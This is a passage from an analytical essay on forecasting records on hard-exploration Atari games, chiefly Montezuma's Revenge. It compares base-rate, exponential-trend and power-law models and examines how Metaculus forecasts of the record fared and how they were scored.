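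The pooled jump sizes are similar, with a typical ratio of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 0.48 on the log scale. But the upper quartile of the forecast falls from 327,000 to 239,000, because the chance of no change is now almost 75% and the upper quartile therefore lies among the smallest jumps. If that chance rose by another two points, the upper quartile would be 196,312. An upper quartile this sensitive is a poor summary of the forecast, so it is better to state the chance of a new record separately.

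Pooling also makes the rate look better established than it is, because the exponent is 8 but only five papers produced the eight records.

The error is larger for the chance of a record on at least one of the three games. Treating the games as separate gives 36 game-months in the next year and a 59% chance of at least one record. At least six papers since June 2016 have set a record on one or more of these games, including Never Give Up, whose Pitfall! score is the first in that game's count. Six papers in 126 months imply only a 42% chance of another within a year.

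The three games may also behave differently in future. GowU's disputed score on Pitfall! is close to the maximum, so past jumps in that game's record don't help predict the next one. Pooling the games works better for estimating the typical size of a jump on games that still have room for higher scores than for estimating when the next jump will come.

### The unfinished wait

Leaving out the time since the last record raises the estimated rate of new records. Three records were set in the 56 months from June 2016 to February 2021, or 0.64 per year. Counting only the 31 months up to the last record, in January 2019, gives 1.16 per year, nearly twice as many. The estimated chance of no record in the next 11 months then falls from 58% to 40%, and over 24 months from 34% to 18%.

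The shorter count is biased toward a high rate because it always stops at a record, so it leaves out only months without a new one. Here it omits the 25 months after Go-Explore's score, which are evidence for a low rate.

Sevilla and Erdil's example of Chilean earthquakes shows how to include the unfinished wait since the last event. They use three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, with gaps of four years and one year between them, followed by seven years without another. A gap of g years that ends in an earthquake multiplies the likelihood by λe^(−λg). The unfinished wait multiplies it by e^(−7λ), without the λ in front because no earthquake has ended it. The likelihood is therefore λ²e^(−12λ), and the chance of no such earthquake in the next 7.5 years is (12/19.5)², or 38%. Leaving out the last seven years would lower that chance to (5/12.5)², or 16%.

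In December 2026 the bias is small, because only nine months have passed since GowU first appeared. Ignoring those months lowers the chance of no change from 69% to 68%. The error grows the longer the wait for a new record, so it is worst during a plateau, when overestimating the rate does the most harm.

### Clustered records

Four of the 11 calendar years from 2016 to 2026 had at least one record (2016, 2018, 2019 and 2026). The other seven had none, which is about what a constant rate would produce. Including the pseudo-count agent's record this time, there were five records in 11 years, or 0.45 per year. A Poisson process at that rate would leave 11 × exp(−0.45), or about seven, years without a record.

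The timing of the records is strong evidence against a constant rate. Six of the seven years without a record were consecutive, and three of the records came within about three months, between October 2018 and January 2019. If the four records after June 2016 had fallen at random over 126 months, the chance that three of them would land within three months of each other would be about 0.7%. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the test was chosen after the cluster was seen in the data.

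If records fall at a constant rate, the time since the last one doesn't affect the chance of another soon. It probably did in late 2018, when several teams were working on exploration at once. Most researchers later moved on to other goals. A single average rate is too low for a period like late 2018 and too high for the plateau after it. The formula with an uncertain rate has the same problem, because it still assumes that the rate never changes.

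Three records were set in the 31 months before January 2019, or 1.16 per year, and one in the 95 months since, or 0.13 per year. The chance of no record in the next 12 months is 31% at the first rate and 88% at the second. Choosing the split in hindsight exaggerates the contrast, but the forecast still depends on whether GowU marks the start of another period of frequent records. There is little sign of one so far, as no later agent has beaten GowU's score.

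A more sophisticated model could let the rate switch between busy and quiet periods, but there are too few periods to fit it. Erdil and Sevilla had a similar problem with sudden changes of pace in speedrun records. Only a few of their 25 series contained such a change, and none appeared to contain two, so they left the problem to later work.

One simple correction is to count the three records of 2018–19 as a single burst. That leaves two events in 126 months and raises the chance of no change over the next year to (126/138)², or 83%. In February 2021 it would have given an 84% chance of no change over 11 months and 70% over 24 months, much closer to what happened. Counting bursts makes a rise less likely but potentially larger, since a burst can include several jumps, and the 2018–19 burst raised the record 12-fold. The correction benefits from hindsight, because it is easier to tell years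 later that a burst has ended than it is at the time.

Another approach assumes that new records become rarer as the record rises. In this model, researchers make attempts at a steady pace, and each attempt's score is an independent draw from the same distribution. The best attempt over T + h months is equally likely to come at any time, so the chance that it comes in the first T months, with no new record in the next h, is T/(T + h). If attempts are counted from June 2013, T is 162 and the chance of no record in the next 12 months is 162/174, or 93%. In February 2021, the same calculation would have given an 89% chance of no record in the next 11 months and a 79% chance of none in the next 24.

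Those numbers fit the plateau well, but the assumptions behind them are doubtful. Erdil and Sevilla show that under this model, the total time needed to reach each new record grows by a factor of about 2.7, and so do the gaps between records. In the speedruns and machine learning benchmarks they studied, the gaps stayed constant or lengthened slowly. The gaps on Montezuma's Revenge since 2016 fit neither pattern, at 28 months, between about a week and a month, nearly three months, and 86 months. New methods also build on old ones, so later attempts aren't drawn from the same distribution as earlier ones. The 93% is best treated as a high estimate and the 31% from the busy period as a low one.

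### The largest possible jump

Past jumps are a reasonable guide to the typical size of the next one, but a poor one to the size of the largest. If five jumps come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, whatever the distribution looks like. The next jump on Montezuma's Revenge therefore has a one-in-five chance of being larger than all four so far. In February 2021, after three jumps, the chance was one in four, and the next jump, GowU's, was the largest of the four. We can't use this argument to estimate how much larger a new maximum might be.

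Four jumps are too few to rule out that very large ones are common. If one jump in five were tenfold or more, the chance of seeing none in four would be 41%, and if half were that large, it would be 6%.

The normal curve ignores this uncertainty because it treats the mean and the spread as known. Under that curve, one jump in 40 multiplies the record by more than 7.6, which would take it above about 1.5 million. Student's t-distribution accounts for the fact that both were estimated from four values, and it raises the threshold to 17.6, or about 3.4 million. The choice of curve changes the upper tail of the forecast but hardly affects the middle.

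Larger collections of records also suggest that four jumps understate how much jump sizes vary. Erdil and Sevilla studied 1,552 improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks. In their model, 95% of improvements at a given stage of a benchmark fall within a range whose top is about 54 times its bottom, and about one improvement in 50 is ten times as large as recent ones. On Montezuma's Revenge, the largest of the four logs is only 4.3 times the smallest.

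But their figures don't transfer directly to Atari. They come only from measures such as accuracy and error rate, which lie between 0% and 100%, with improvements measured on a scale suited to those limits. A jump "ten times as large" in the log of an Atari score would multiply the record by about 20,000, to nearly four billion points. The game limits how large a jump can be, so the distribution of past jumps must stop applying at some point, but four records are too few to show where.

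## Can a fitted curve predict the next record?

On Montezuma's Revenge, fitted curves would have done worse than a forecast of no change. An exponential trend fitted in February 2021 would have predicted a record of 251,000 to 360,000 points for February 2023, depending on the fitting method. The record was still 43,791 then.

Unlike a base rate, a fitted curve uses the order of past records, so in principle it can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Forecasters have tried curves based on exponential growth, on records being the best of many independent attempts, and on improvements that shrink over time.

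### Exponential trends

An exponential trend assumes that the score doubles in a fixed time, d:

score after t months = starting score × 2^(t/d)

The logarithm of the score then rises in a straight line, and the slope of the best-fitting line through past scores gives d. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) fitted such lines to the best median human-normalised score over the 57 standard games. The median doubled about every 12 months when agents could use unlimited frames, and about every 23 months when they had 200 million. Dorner calls both slopes fairly uncertain because few results set a new record.

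The gap between the two trends suggests that about half of the progress came from more practice. Between 2015 and 2020, the largest projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, doubling every seven months. At that pace, a leading agent in March 2026 would have used more than 100 trillion frames. GowU used 19 to 24 billion on Montezuma's Revenge, so the growth in practice, one of the main causes of the faster trend, had stopped on that game.

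The doubling time also depends on which points the line goes through. Dorner compares three choices:

1. Fit only the results that set a record.
2. Fit one point for every publication, using the best score known on that date, even if the new paper did not improve on it.
3. Fit the record at every moment in time, which makes it a step function that is flat between records.

If the line is fitted only to record jumps, a plateau adds no points, so it doesn't affect the slope. If the line is fitted to every published score, each paper that falls short of the record flattens it, but the result depends on when those papers appeared. Fitting the step function counts the whole plateau, but the forecaster has to choose an end date, and weak early results can strongly affect the fit.

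The choice of what to fit matters most when there are few records. Dorner mainly studied sample efficiency, which doubles when an agent needs half as many frames to reach the same score. In one comparison, the record for fewest frames needed to match the median score of C51, a 2017 agent, changed only once in three years, near the start. Fitting only the jumps gave a doubling time of 1.2 months, while fitting every publication gave 17.8 months. Fitting the step function gave 25.6 months if it ended in November 2019 and 42.6 months if it ended in August 2020. Dorner's doubling times of 12 and 23 months for the median score come from fitting only the jumps, so they may be too short.

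The same thing happens on Montezuma's Revenge. The table starts with the pseudo-count agent of June 2016. The column for every publication also includes Never Give Up, Agent57, MEME, BYOL-Hindsight, RECODE and Wayfarer from the dates they appeared, although none of them set a record on this game.

| Data up to | Doubling time, jumps only | Every publication | Step function |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 13 months | 12 months | 11 months |
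| February 2026 | 13 months | 26 months | 28 months |
| December 2026 | 22 months | 25 months | 27 months |

After five more years without a record, the value in the first column was still 13 months, while the values in the other two had more than doubled. Extending the line through the earlier jumps to March 2026, when GowU appeared, gives 1.8 million points, nine times GowU's score.

The other two methods were no better at the start of the plateau. In February 2021 they gave slightly shorter doubling times than the jumps did, because most of the plateau had yet to happen. By February 2026, the line through every publication predicted about 162,000 points for the following month, reasonably close to GowU's 196,312, but it had been above the actual record for four years. A rising line will eventually meet a record that moves in steps, so the near match is little evidence that the line can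 predict when the next step will come.

Refitting the lines in December 2026 gives forecasts for December 2027 of 447,000 points from the jumps, 308,000 from all publications and 190,000 from the step function. The last is impossible because it is below the current record.

A forecaster can avoid that by starting from the current record and applying only the growth rate, but in 2019 the forecast would still have been too high. Starting from Go-Explore's 43,763 points, a 12-month doubling time gives 6.3 million points by March 2026, and a 23-month doubling time gives 584,000. The actual rise amounts to one doubling every 40 months.

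An exponential curve also keeps rising past the limits of a game. If the record on Pitfall! doubled every year, it would pass the maximum of 112,000 in less than two months. In a similar example from Dorner, the trend for a simulated walking robot implies that an agent could learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years. A score of zero has no logarithm, so no exponential trend could be fitted to Pitfall! before 2020. Lintunen and Machado know of no agent learning from a single copy of the game that has scored above zero, so there is still no trend to fit for such agents.

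### What a median leaves out

Dorner's trend would be a poor guide to the hard games even if the fit were perfect, because it is based on the median over 57 games, which is the 29th-highest score. If an agent that scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge improved to 196,312 points, a human-normalised score of 41, and nothing else changed, that game would move from the bottom of the list to near the top. The median would rise only to the score of the next game up.

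An agent can also have an excellent median score and fail completely on the hardest games. Dorner gives MuZero's median score as 731% of the human reference after 200 million frames, but MuZero scored zero on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! in the comparison published with Agent57.

The two kinds of progress have also happened at different times. Dorner found almost no improvement in sample efficiency during 2016, the year in which the pseudo-count agent raised the record on Montezuma's Revenge from about 11 points to 3,700. The median barely changed in 2020 either, when Agent57 passed the human reference on all 57 games. Dorner attributes this to researchers turning to games that have little effect on the median.

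Dorner's explanation for the stagnation of 2016 may still apply to hard games. A breakthrough makes easier improvements possible, researchers use these up, and progress then stalls until another breakthrough. Distributional methods, which predict a range of possible returns instead of an average, appeared in 2017, and several improved versions soon followed. The records on Montezuma's Revenge in 2018–19 cluster in a similar way, and an exponential curve cannot reproduce this pattern.

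### Independent attempts

The model of independent draws, which gave the high estimate of a 93% chance of no record in the next 12 months, considers only the order of the scores. Each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the nth attempt sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records is:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

A hundred attempts produce about 5.2 records on average, and a thousand produce only about 7.5. The shape of the score distribution makes no difference, as long as ties are impossible.

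The waits between records get longer for the same reason. A record set on attempt N has an even chance of standing for another N attempts. Erdil and Sevilla prove that the natural logarithm of the number of attempts rises by about 1 on average from one record to the next, so the number of attempts typically grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Some waits are far longer, and the probability of a long wait falls so slowly with its length that the ordinary average wait is infinite.

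If attempts come at a constant rate, the calendar time between records should grow by the same factor. Erdil and Sevilla reject this because the gaps in their data grew far more slowly, if at all. They consider the mismatch too obvious to need a statistical test.

The evidence from Montezuma's Revenge is weaker but supports the same conclusion. If steady attempts began in June 2013, the pseudo-count agent came in month 36, and December 2026 is month 162. The expected number of later records over that period is ln(162/36), or 1.5. There were four, and the chance of at least four is about 7%.

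The model does not explain the cluster of records just before the long plateau. It predicts about 0.05 records in the three months up to Go-Explore's record in month 67, but there were three. The plateau itself is consistent with the model, which gives a 44% chance of no record for another 86 months after Go-Explore.

One possible repair is to let the rate of attempts grow. If the total number of attempts increases by the same percentage each year, ln n rises linearly and records arrive at a constant average rate. The constant-rate forecast of 0.38 records per year would correspond to a total that grows by 46% a year. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that such growth could come from combining ideas, since N ideas have 2ᴺ possible combinations.

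Erdil and Sevilla are not persuaded by a good fit, because anyone free to choose both the rate of attempts and the distribution of scores can fit any series of records. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the model. For Montezuma's Revenge, one could assume many attempts in 2018 and few after 2019. This may be true, since researchers did turn to other goals, but it only helps a forecaster who can predict how many researchers will work on the game next year.

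### Shrinking improvements

Erdil and Sevilla's own model predicts the size of the next improvement. It assumes that improvements tend to shrink as records accumulate. For a benchmark c with error rate R after its tth record, the model is:

log[σ⁻¹(Rₜ) − σ⁻¹(Rₜ₊₁)] = α_c + β_c log t + ε

The function σ⁻¹(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) turns an error rate into log-odds. On this scale, a fall from 2% to 1% is a large improvement, although it is only one percentage point. The parameter α_c sets the size of the benchmark's first improvement, β_c sets how quickly later ones shrink, and ε is random variation. Without ε, the size of the tth improvement follows a power law, proportional to t^β_c.

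"Random effects" means that each benchmark has its own coefficients, drawn from a distribution that all benchmarks share. The estimates for a benchmark with only two or three records can therefore use information from the others. In the version that Erdil and Sevilla fitted to machine learning, only α varies noticeably between benchmarks. Its average is −1.545, and β is −0.573.

With those values, the typical first improvement is 0.21 units of log-odds and the typical eighth is 0.065. If the error rate were 20%, the first would reduce it to 16.8% and the eighth only to 19.0%.

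The data were 1,552 improvements from Papers with Code. Erdil and Sevilla took the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, hid the last one on each, and predicted it from the rest. The mean L2 error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 16.93%, compared with 24.04% for a forecast of no change. A model in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%, so we can't conclude from the data that a power law is the right shape.

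The gain is real, but the comparison favors the model because every hidden result was an improvement, so the forecast of no change was certain to be wrong. If the question is about the record on a fixed date, no change can be correct, as it was for seven years on Montezuma's Revenge.

In their speedrunning study, Erdil and Sevilla predicted the dates of future records by fitting a line to the logarithm of the gaps between past records and using it to simulate future gaps. If the line implied that gaps were shrinking, they drew at random from past gaps instead, because they doubted that records could keep arriving faster and faster. They combined the simulated dates with a power law for the sizes of the improvements, and the result beat a forecast of no change eight weeks ahead. But they began forecasting only after a category had at least 15 records, and Montezuma's Revenge has had five since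 June 2016, including the first.

### How large an exceptional improvement can be

The 54-fold range of improvement sizes comes from the model's random variation, which has a standard deviation of about 1 on a natural logarithmic scale. At a given stage, 95% of improvements therefore fall within two standard deviations, or between 1/7.4 and 7.4 times the typical size. The top of that range is about 54 (e⁴) times the bottom.

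The estimate that a tenfold larger improvement happens about once in fifty times comes from the same calculation. Erdil and Sevilla imagine a benchmark whose first improvement was 1 unit of log-odds. After about 55 improvements, the typical size has fallen to 0.135. Another improvement of 1 unit would then be 7.4 times the typical size, or two standard deviations above it, which has a probability of about 2%. "Tenfold" is therefore rounded up from 7.4, and an improvement of exactly ten times the typical size would happen about once in 94 times. The estimate agrees with the data, since about 2% of the model's errors were as large as a factor of 7.4.

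An improvement of 0.135 units lowers a 20% error rate to 17.9%, and an improvement of one unit lowers it to 8.4%.

### The power law on Atari

Unlike those benchmarks, most Atari games have no known maximum score, but Pitfall! has one, so it allows a direct test. If an agent's error rate is the share of the 112,000 points that it misses, the rate was 92.5% for Never Give Up, 83.3% for Agent57 and 9.0% for GowU. It fell by 0.91 units of log-odds from Never Give Up to Agent57, and by 3.92 from Agent57 to GowU.

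After Agent57, the fitted model would have predicted a second improvement of about 0.18 units, because it relies mostly on what is typical of other benchmarks. That predicted improvement would have raised the record from 18,756 to about 21,700, with a 97.5% chance of the record staying below 59,000. GowU scored 101,972. RECODE may have come close to the maximum three years earlier, in which case the unexpectedly large improvement came in 2023.

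On Montezuma's Revenge, the missing maximum matters less than one might expect. While scores are far below the ceiling, a change in log-odds is almost equal to the logarithm of the jump ratio, and the ceiling cancels out. The model's typical improvements can therefore be compared with the actual jumps:

| Record | Typical jump ratio in the model | Actual jump ratio |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 1.24 | 2.20 |
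| PPO+CoEX | 1.15 | 1.42 |
| Go-Explore | 1.12 | 3.79 |
| GowU (disputed) | 1.10 | 4.49 |

Every jump was larger than the model's typical jump, and the last two were more than ten times that size on the logarithmic scale. The comparison is least exact for GowU, whose score may no longer be far below a practical ceiling. Even so, the average machine learning benchmark is clearly a bad reference class for this game.

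The speedrunning version of the model might seem a better match, since it uses the ratio between successive records and needs no ceiling:

log log(Rₜ/Rₜ₊₁) = α_c + β_c log t + ε

R is now the time taken to finish the game. Erdil and Sevilla used 1,731 records in 25 categories, fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the later ones. The model's error was 3.20%, compared with 3.33% for predicting no change. The advantage was small but consistent enough to be statistically significant.

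The curve can be adapted to Montezuma's Revenge by replacing times with scores and inverting the ratio. Fitting it to the game's four jumps since June 2016 gives a β of +0.57, which would mean that jumps are growing and that the typical next one is 4.0-fold. Adding the 346-fold jump of 2016 changes β to −0.86, which would mean that jumps are shrinking and that the typical next one is 1.9-fold. Whether the curve bends up or down therefore depends on a single jump from a record near zero, and the data give no basis for deciding whether to include it.

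On both Pitfall! and Venture, the second jump was larger than the first. But GowU produced both of those second jumps, as well as the largest recent jump on Montezuma's Revenge, so they are evidence more about one unusually successful method than about a general trend.

The random variation transfers even less well. With a standard deviation of 1, the four recent jumps would imply a 95% range of about 1.1 to 580 for jump ratios. The upper end would take the Montezuma's Revenge record to 114 million points. The power law is still a useful reminder that the next improvement may be very different from the last, but it gives no usable range for an unbounded score.

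### Newer methods for extrapolating benchmarks

Most recent work on extrapolation concerns language models. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting curves to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Using an S-shaped curve to predict scores directly from release dates gave an average error of 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best method predicted a model's general ability from its release date, then its score from that ability, and had an average error of 0.082.

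With a similar method, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified by early 2026. An S-shaped curve needs an upper limit, which is 100% for most benchmarks. For the rest, the forecaster has to choose one. For RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, Pimpale and colleagues used 1.67, based on estimates by the benchmark's designers. Montezuma's Revenge has no comparable figure. The human world record can't serve as the limit, because one agent with domain knowledge has already averaged more than that.

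Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, address a different problem, which is that a single benchmark is informative only for a short time. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how quickly scores rise, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds back into a percentage. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Extending this line gives a forecast for October 2028.

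The method depends on having results for many models on the same benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues excluded any model with results on three or fewer. GowU's published scores cover only three Atari games. Ho and colleagues also assume that one number can describe a model's ability, which is a useful simplification for language models but a poor one for these games. MuZero was excellent on most of the 57 games but scored nothing on the hardest.

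When nearly all models score close to zero on a benchmark, the data cover only the flat beginning of the curve and give little indication of where it will start to rise. This problem applies to hard exploration games, including Pitfall! until 2020.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same approach to continuously updated data. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, with scores from 2023 onward. Four of the five records set on Montezuma's Revenge since June 2016 came before 2023. Even with a reliable forecast of the index, we would not know whether anyone will build an agent for this game.

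Fitted curves also stop being useful near the top of a benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examines 14 benchmarks and treats scores above 90% as saturated, because the best models' scores are then too close to distinguish between them. By that standard, Pitfall! is saturated, since GowU has reached 91% of the maximum score.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) supports forecasting no change, though in a different setting. It tested 19 language models on questions from successive years and months. The latest score predicted the next year's accuracy with about a third less error than the average of all earlier scores. On monthly data, every time-series method tried did better still. But the study followed the accuracy of fixed models as the questions changed, and that accuracy drifts gradually. A record that stays flat for 86 months and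 then rises 4.5-fold has no drift for such methods to detect. Simple exponential smoothing, one of the methods tested, averages recent values with older ones, so soon after a jump it would forecast a score below the existing record.

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that extending a trend in scores is meaningless unless the scores have natural units. A better curve would not solve this problem. Lizka disclaims expertise in benchmarking, but Montezuma's Revenge illustrates the point. Ecoffet and colleagues report that every level after the third is nearly identical to the third. They trained Go-Explore's policies with domain knowledge on sequences that stopped at the end of level 3 and were worth 35,200 to 51,900 points. The finished policies cleared 49.7 levels on average and scored 666,474.

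Once an agent can clear that repeating level, its score mostly reflects how long it survives. If it clears each level with a fixed probability and the game ends at the first failure, it clears nine levels on average at 90% and 19 at 95%. The score roughly doubles, even though the agent has discovered nothing new. In the first room, by contrast, an agent may need a new method of exploration to gain its first 100 points.

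## How well did forecasters predict the Montezuma's Revenge record?

In early 2021, the record on Montezuma's Revenge was 43,791 points, and the median forecast on Metaculus for February 2023 was 1.084 million. The record in February 2023 was still 43,791. Exponential trends would have predicted 251,000 to 360,000, which was also too high but much closer.

### Two forecasts from early 2021

Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the highest Montezuma's Revenge score by a machine learning model "un-augmented with domain knowledge" as of two dates, 14 January 2022 and 14 February 2023. Forecasting closed ten months before the first date and 22 months before the second.

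Each forecaster drew a probability curve over a range from the existing record to 1.5 million points. They could put probability above that range but not below it, since a record cannot fall. Metaculus combined the curves into a community prediction, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and a Metaculus prediction, which also accounts for each forecaster's track record.

| | 14 January 2022 | 14 February 2023 |
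|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 42 | 35 |
| Community prediction, lower quartile | 46,770 | 137,400 |
| Community prediction, median | 80,950 | 1,084,000 |
| Community prediction, upper quartile | 379,500 | above 1.5 million |
| Community's chance of more than 1.5 million | 12.8% | 38.9% |
| Metaculus prediction, lower quartile | 44,322 | 98,544 |
| Metaculus prediction, median | 45,357 | 1,483,982 |
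| Metaculus prediction, upper quartile | 140,920 | above 1.5 million |
| Outcome | 43,791 | 43,791 |

For the first date, the median of the Metaculus prediction was only 3.6% too high, while the community median was 1.8 times the outcome. For the second date, the community median was 25 times too high and the median of the Metaculus prediction was 34 times too high.

The forecasters overestimated both the chance of a new record and its likely size. In Metaculus's community prediction for 2023, the lower quartile was three times the existing record, so the implied chance of no new record must have been below 25%. The base-rate formula gave a 34% chance of no new record by the same date, and a median score of about 70,000. The forecasters' figure is closer to the 18% that the formula gives when it leaves out the two years without a record since Go-Explore. Forecasters may have made the mistake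 of ignoring those years, since the three records of 2018–19 were the most recent evidence they had.

For 2022, the community's probability of no change is harder to determine. Metaculus's community prediction put a 25% chance on a score below 46,770 and a 50% chance on one below 80,950. A smooth curve can't assign a probability to exactly 43,791, so forecasters who expected no change had to draw a narrow peak just above it, and part of that peak may have extended past 46,770. The community's probability of no change was probably between 25% and 50%, compared with 58% from the base rate.

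### No change or a leap

The second forecast, a Metaculus prediction, had two peaks, one next to the existing record and one near the top of the range. A quarter of the probability was on scores below 98,544, about half on scores above 1.48 million, and only about a quarter on scores in between.

Forecasters had reason to consider a large jump in the record. When Ecoffet and colleagues first announced Go-Explore, they reported an average above 400,000 points with domain knowledge and a best score above 2 million. One of their agents had reached level 159, helped by the later levels being nearly identical. By early 2021 the average with domain knowledge was 1.73 million. If someone had matched that without domain knowledge, the unaided record could have gone from 43,791 to over a million in one step.

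The forecasters gave that possibility far too much weight. Domain knowledge had made the high scores possible, and replacing it was an unsolved research problem. Someone also had to want to solve it, and by 2021 most researchers in the field were pursuing other goals. The largest jump in the record since 2016 had been 3.8-fold, so its history gave no reason to expect a 34-fold jump.

The record was not broken until March 2026, when GowU scored 196,312 points. That score was slightly above the lower quartile of the community's forecast for 2023 and fell outside both of the forecast's peaks, in a range that forecasters had considered unlikely.

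A median is a poor summary of a forecast with two peaks. If a forecaster gives a 55% chance of a score near 44,000 and a 45% chance of one near 1.5 million, the median is about 44,000. Moving ten points of probability to the higher score raises the median to 1.5 million, although the forecast has hardly changed. This effect explains part of the 33-fold difference between the two medians of the Metaculus prediction. But forecasters also changed their minds, since the chance of a score below about 141,000 was 75% for the first date and less than 50% for the second.

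The Metaculus prediction was also more extreme than the community's on both dates, with its medians closer to one peak or the other. Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, describes the same weakness in its AI forecasts more generally, saying that the community was overconfident on the numerical AI questions with the worst forecasts and that the adjustments in the Metaculus prediction increased this overconfidence.

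### Why a poor forecast got an excellent score

The median of the Metaculus prediction for February 2023 was 34 times too high, yet the prediction received a log score of 5.34. The mean score for the 69 resolved questions in the same tournament was 0.70. The January 2022 forecast had the highest score, 6.82, and the February 2023 forecast ranked fourth.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the log score of a numerical forecast as:

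log score = ln f(x)

Here x is the outcome and f(x) is the height of the probability curve at x. If the range has length 1, a flat curve has height 1 and scores 0. The rule is "proper", which means forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe.

The score depends only on the height of the forecasters' curve at the outcome. Both Atari outcomes were exactly at the lower end of the range, where forecasters had concentrated probability in case no one beat the existing record. In the Metaculus prediction for 2022, a quarter of the probability was within 531 points of that record. The range covered about 1.46 million points, so a flat curve would have put only 0.036% there. Over those 531 points, the forecasters' curve was on average almost 700 times as high as the flat one, and ln 700 is about 6.5.

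By the same formula, the 2023 score of 5.34 corresponds to a curve about 210 times as high as a flat one at the outcome. Moving the curve's other peak from 1.5 million to 150,000 would have made the forecast much more accurate without changing the score.

The score also depends heavily on how narrow the peak is. Suppose two forecasters both give a 20% chance of no change. One spreads that 20% evenly over the first 1,000 points of the range and gets a log score of 5.7. The other spreads it over the first 10,000 points and gets 3.4, even though they agree about what will happen.

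Metaculus now limits the height of a curve to about 35, so scores of 5.34 and 6.82 would no longer be possible. Its newer baseline score, a rescaled log score averaged over the time the question was open, has a milder form of the same problem. The community predictions scored 168.0 for 2022 and 156.4 for 2023, compared with a site average of 13 and a maximum of 183. Metaculus warns that the score on an individual question is not very informative.

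Another measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), takes the whole curve into account. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. If F(x) is the forecast's probability of an outcome no higher than x, and the true outcome lies at the bottom of the range, the CRPS is:

∫(1 − F(x))² dx

Here x runs from 0 at the bottom of the range to 1 at the top, and lower scores are better. A flat forecast scores about 0.33, and a forecast of no change would have scored 0 in both years. If the probability is spread evenly between the published quartiles, the community prediction scores about 0.07 for 2022 and about 0.36 for 2023. It was much better than a flat forecast in 2022 and slightly worse in 2023, which seems a fairer assessment than the log scores. The 2023 score is rough because it depends on how the probability was spread in the wide gap between the lower quartile and the median.

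The Metaculus community usually forecasts better than it did on the Montezuma's Revenge question. According to *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS, where lower is better) averaged 0.096 on numerical AI questions, compared with 0.172 for flat forecasts.

When a record moves in steps, it would be simpler to ask two questions: whether the record will rise, and how high it will go if it does. A forecaster who gave no change a 20% chance would then get the same score however narrow their peak at the current record was. Their prediction that a new record would exceed a million points would be scored separately.

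### Most other benchmarks rose faster than expected

The two Atari questions were part of a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks as a whole.

The tournament had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Of these, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Prieto took the Metaculus prediction when each question closed and calculated the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome fell. If forecasts are unbiased, the outcomes should be spread evenly over the percentiles. If too many fall near the top, forecasters have underestimated progress.

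Forecasters showed no sign of bias overall across the 69 questions, because opposite errors cancelled out. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but by too little to rule out chance.

Most of the 32 benchmark questions were about recognising images or processing language. Progress exceeded the median forecast on about two thirds of the 32, and forecasters underestimated progress in the category overall. But both Atari results fell at the very bottom of the forecasts, so those forecasts counted as the most extreme kind of overestimate.

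On image and language benchmarks, where many teams were publishing small improvements, forecasters often stayed too close to the existing record, and new papers then beat it before the resolution date. On Montezuma's Revenge, where almost nobody was trying to beat the record, they expected too large a rise. Raising their forecasts to correct for the errors on the other benchmarks would have made them even less accurate on this one. Past bias on a set of benchmarks is therefore a poor basis for correcting a forecast about a hard Atari game, unless records on those benchmarks also rise in rare, large steps.

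Prieto was cautious about the results, which nobody else had thoroughly checked. Some of the measures have little to do with AI progress. The list of the world's fastest supercomputers, for example, mostly covers machines that run numerical simulations. Most questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, and Prieto felt the period since then was different.

Overall accuracy was low. The tournament's mean log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, even though the tournament offered prize money. The two Atari questions contributed a quarter of the total score, and without them the mean would have been 0.54. In a smaller set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020, a group of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77, but only 11 of those questions were numerical.

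Mühlbacher objects that the comparison with the rest of Metaculus is somewhat unfair. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their resolution date, which is unusual there, so their scores at closing are for longer-range forecasts.

Mühlbacher also warns against reading too much into only about 70% of the forecasts beating a flat curve. Even a perfect forecast can lose to a flat one on a single question. For example, a flat forecast for the total of two dice gives each of the 11 possible totals a one in 11 chance. Totals of 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 are each less likely than that, so the flat forecast beats the perfect one when any of them comes up, which happens on a third of throws.

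Prieto found no evidence that forecasts were worse at longer horizons, but the data do not rule it out. The 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per day, which allows a loss of up to 0.7 over a year, as much as the entire mean score. On the Atari questions, extending the horizon by about a year made the forecasts much worse, but the log score fell only from 6.82 to 5.34.

Crowd size made no measurable difference either, probably because every question had at least 25 forecasters. A larger crowd would not have helped with Montezuma's Revenge if its members all had the same wrong idea about how fast records are broken.

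### A date that keeps moving away

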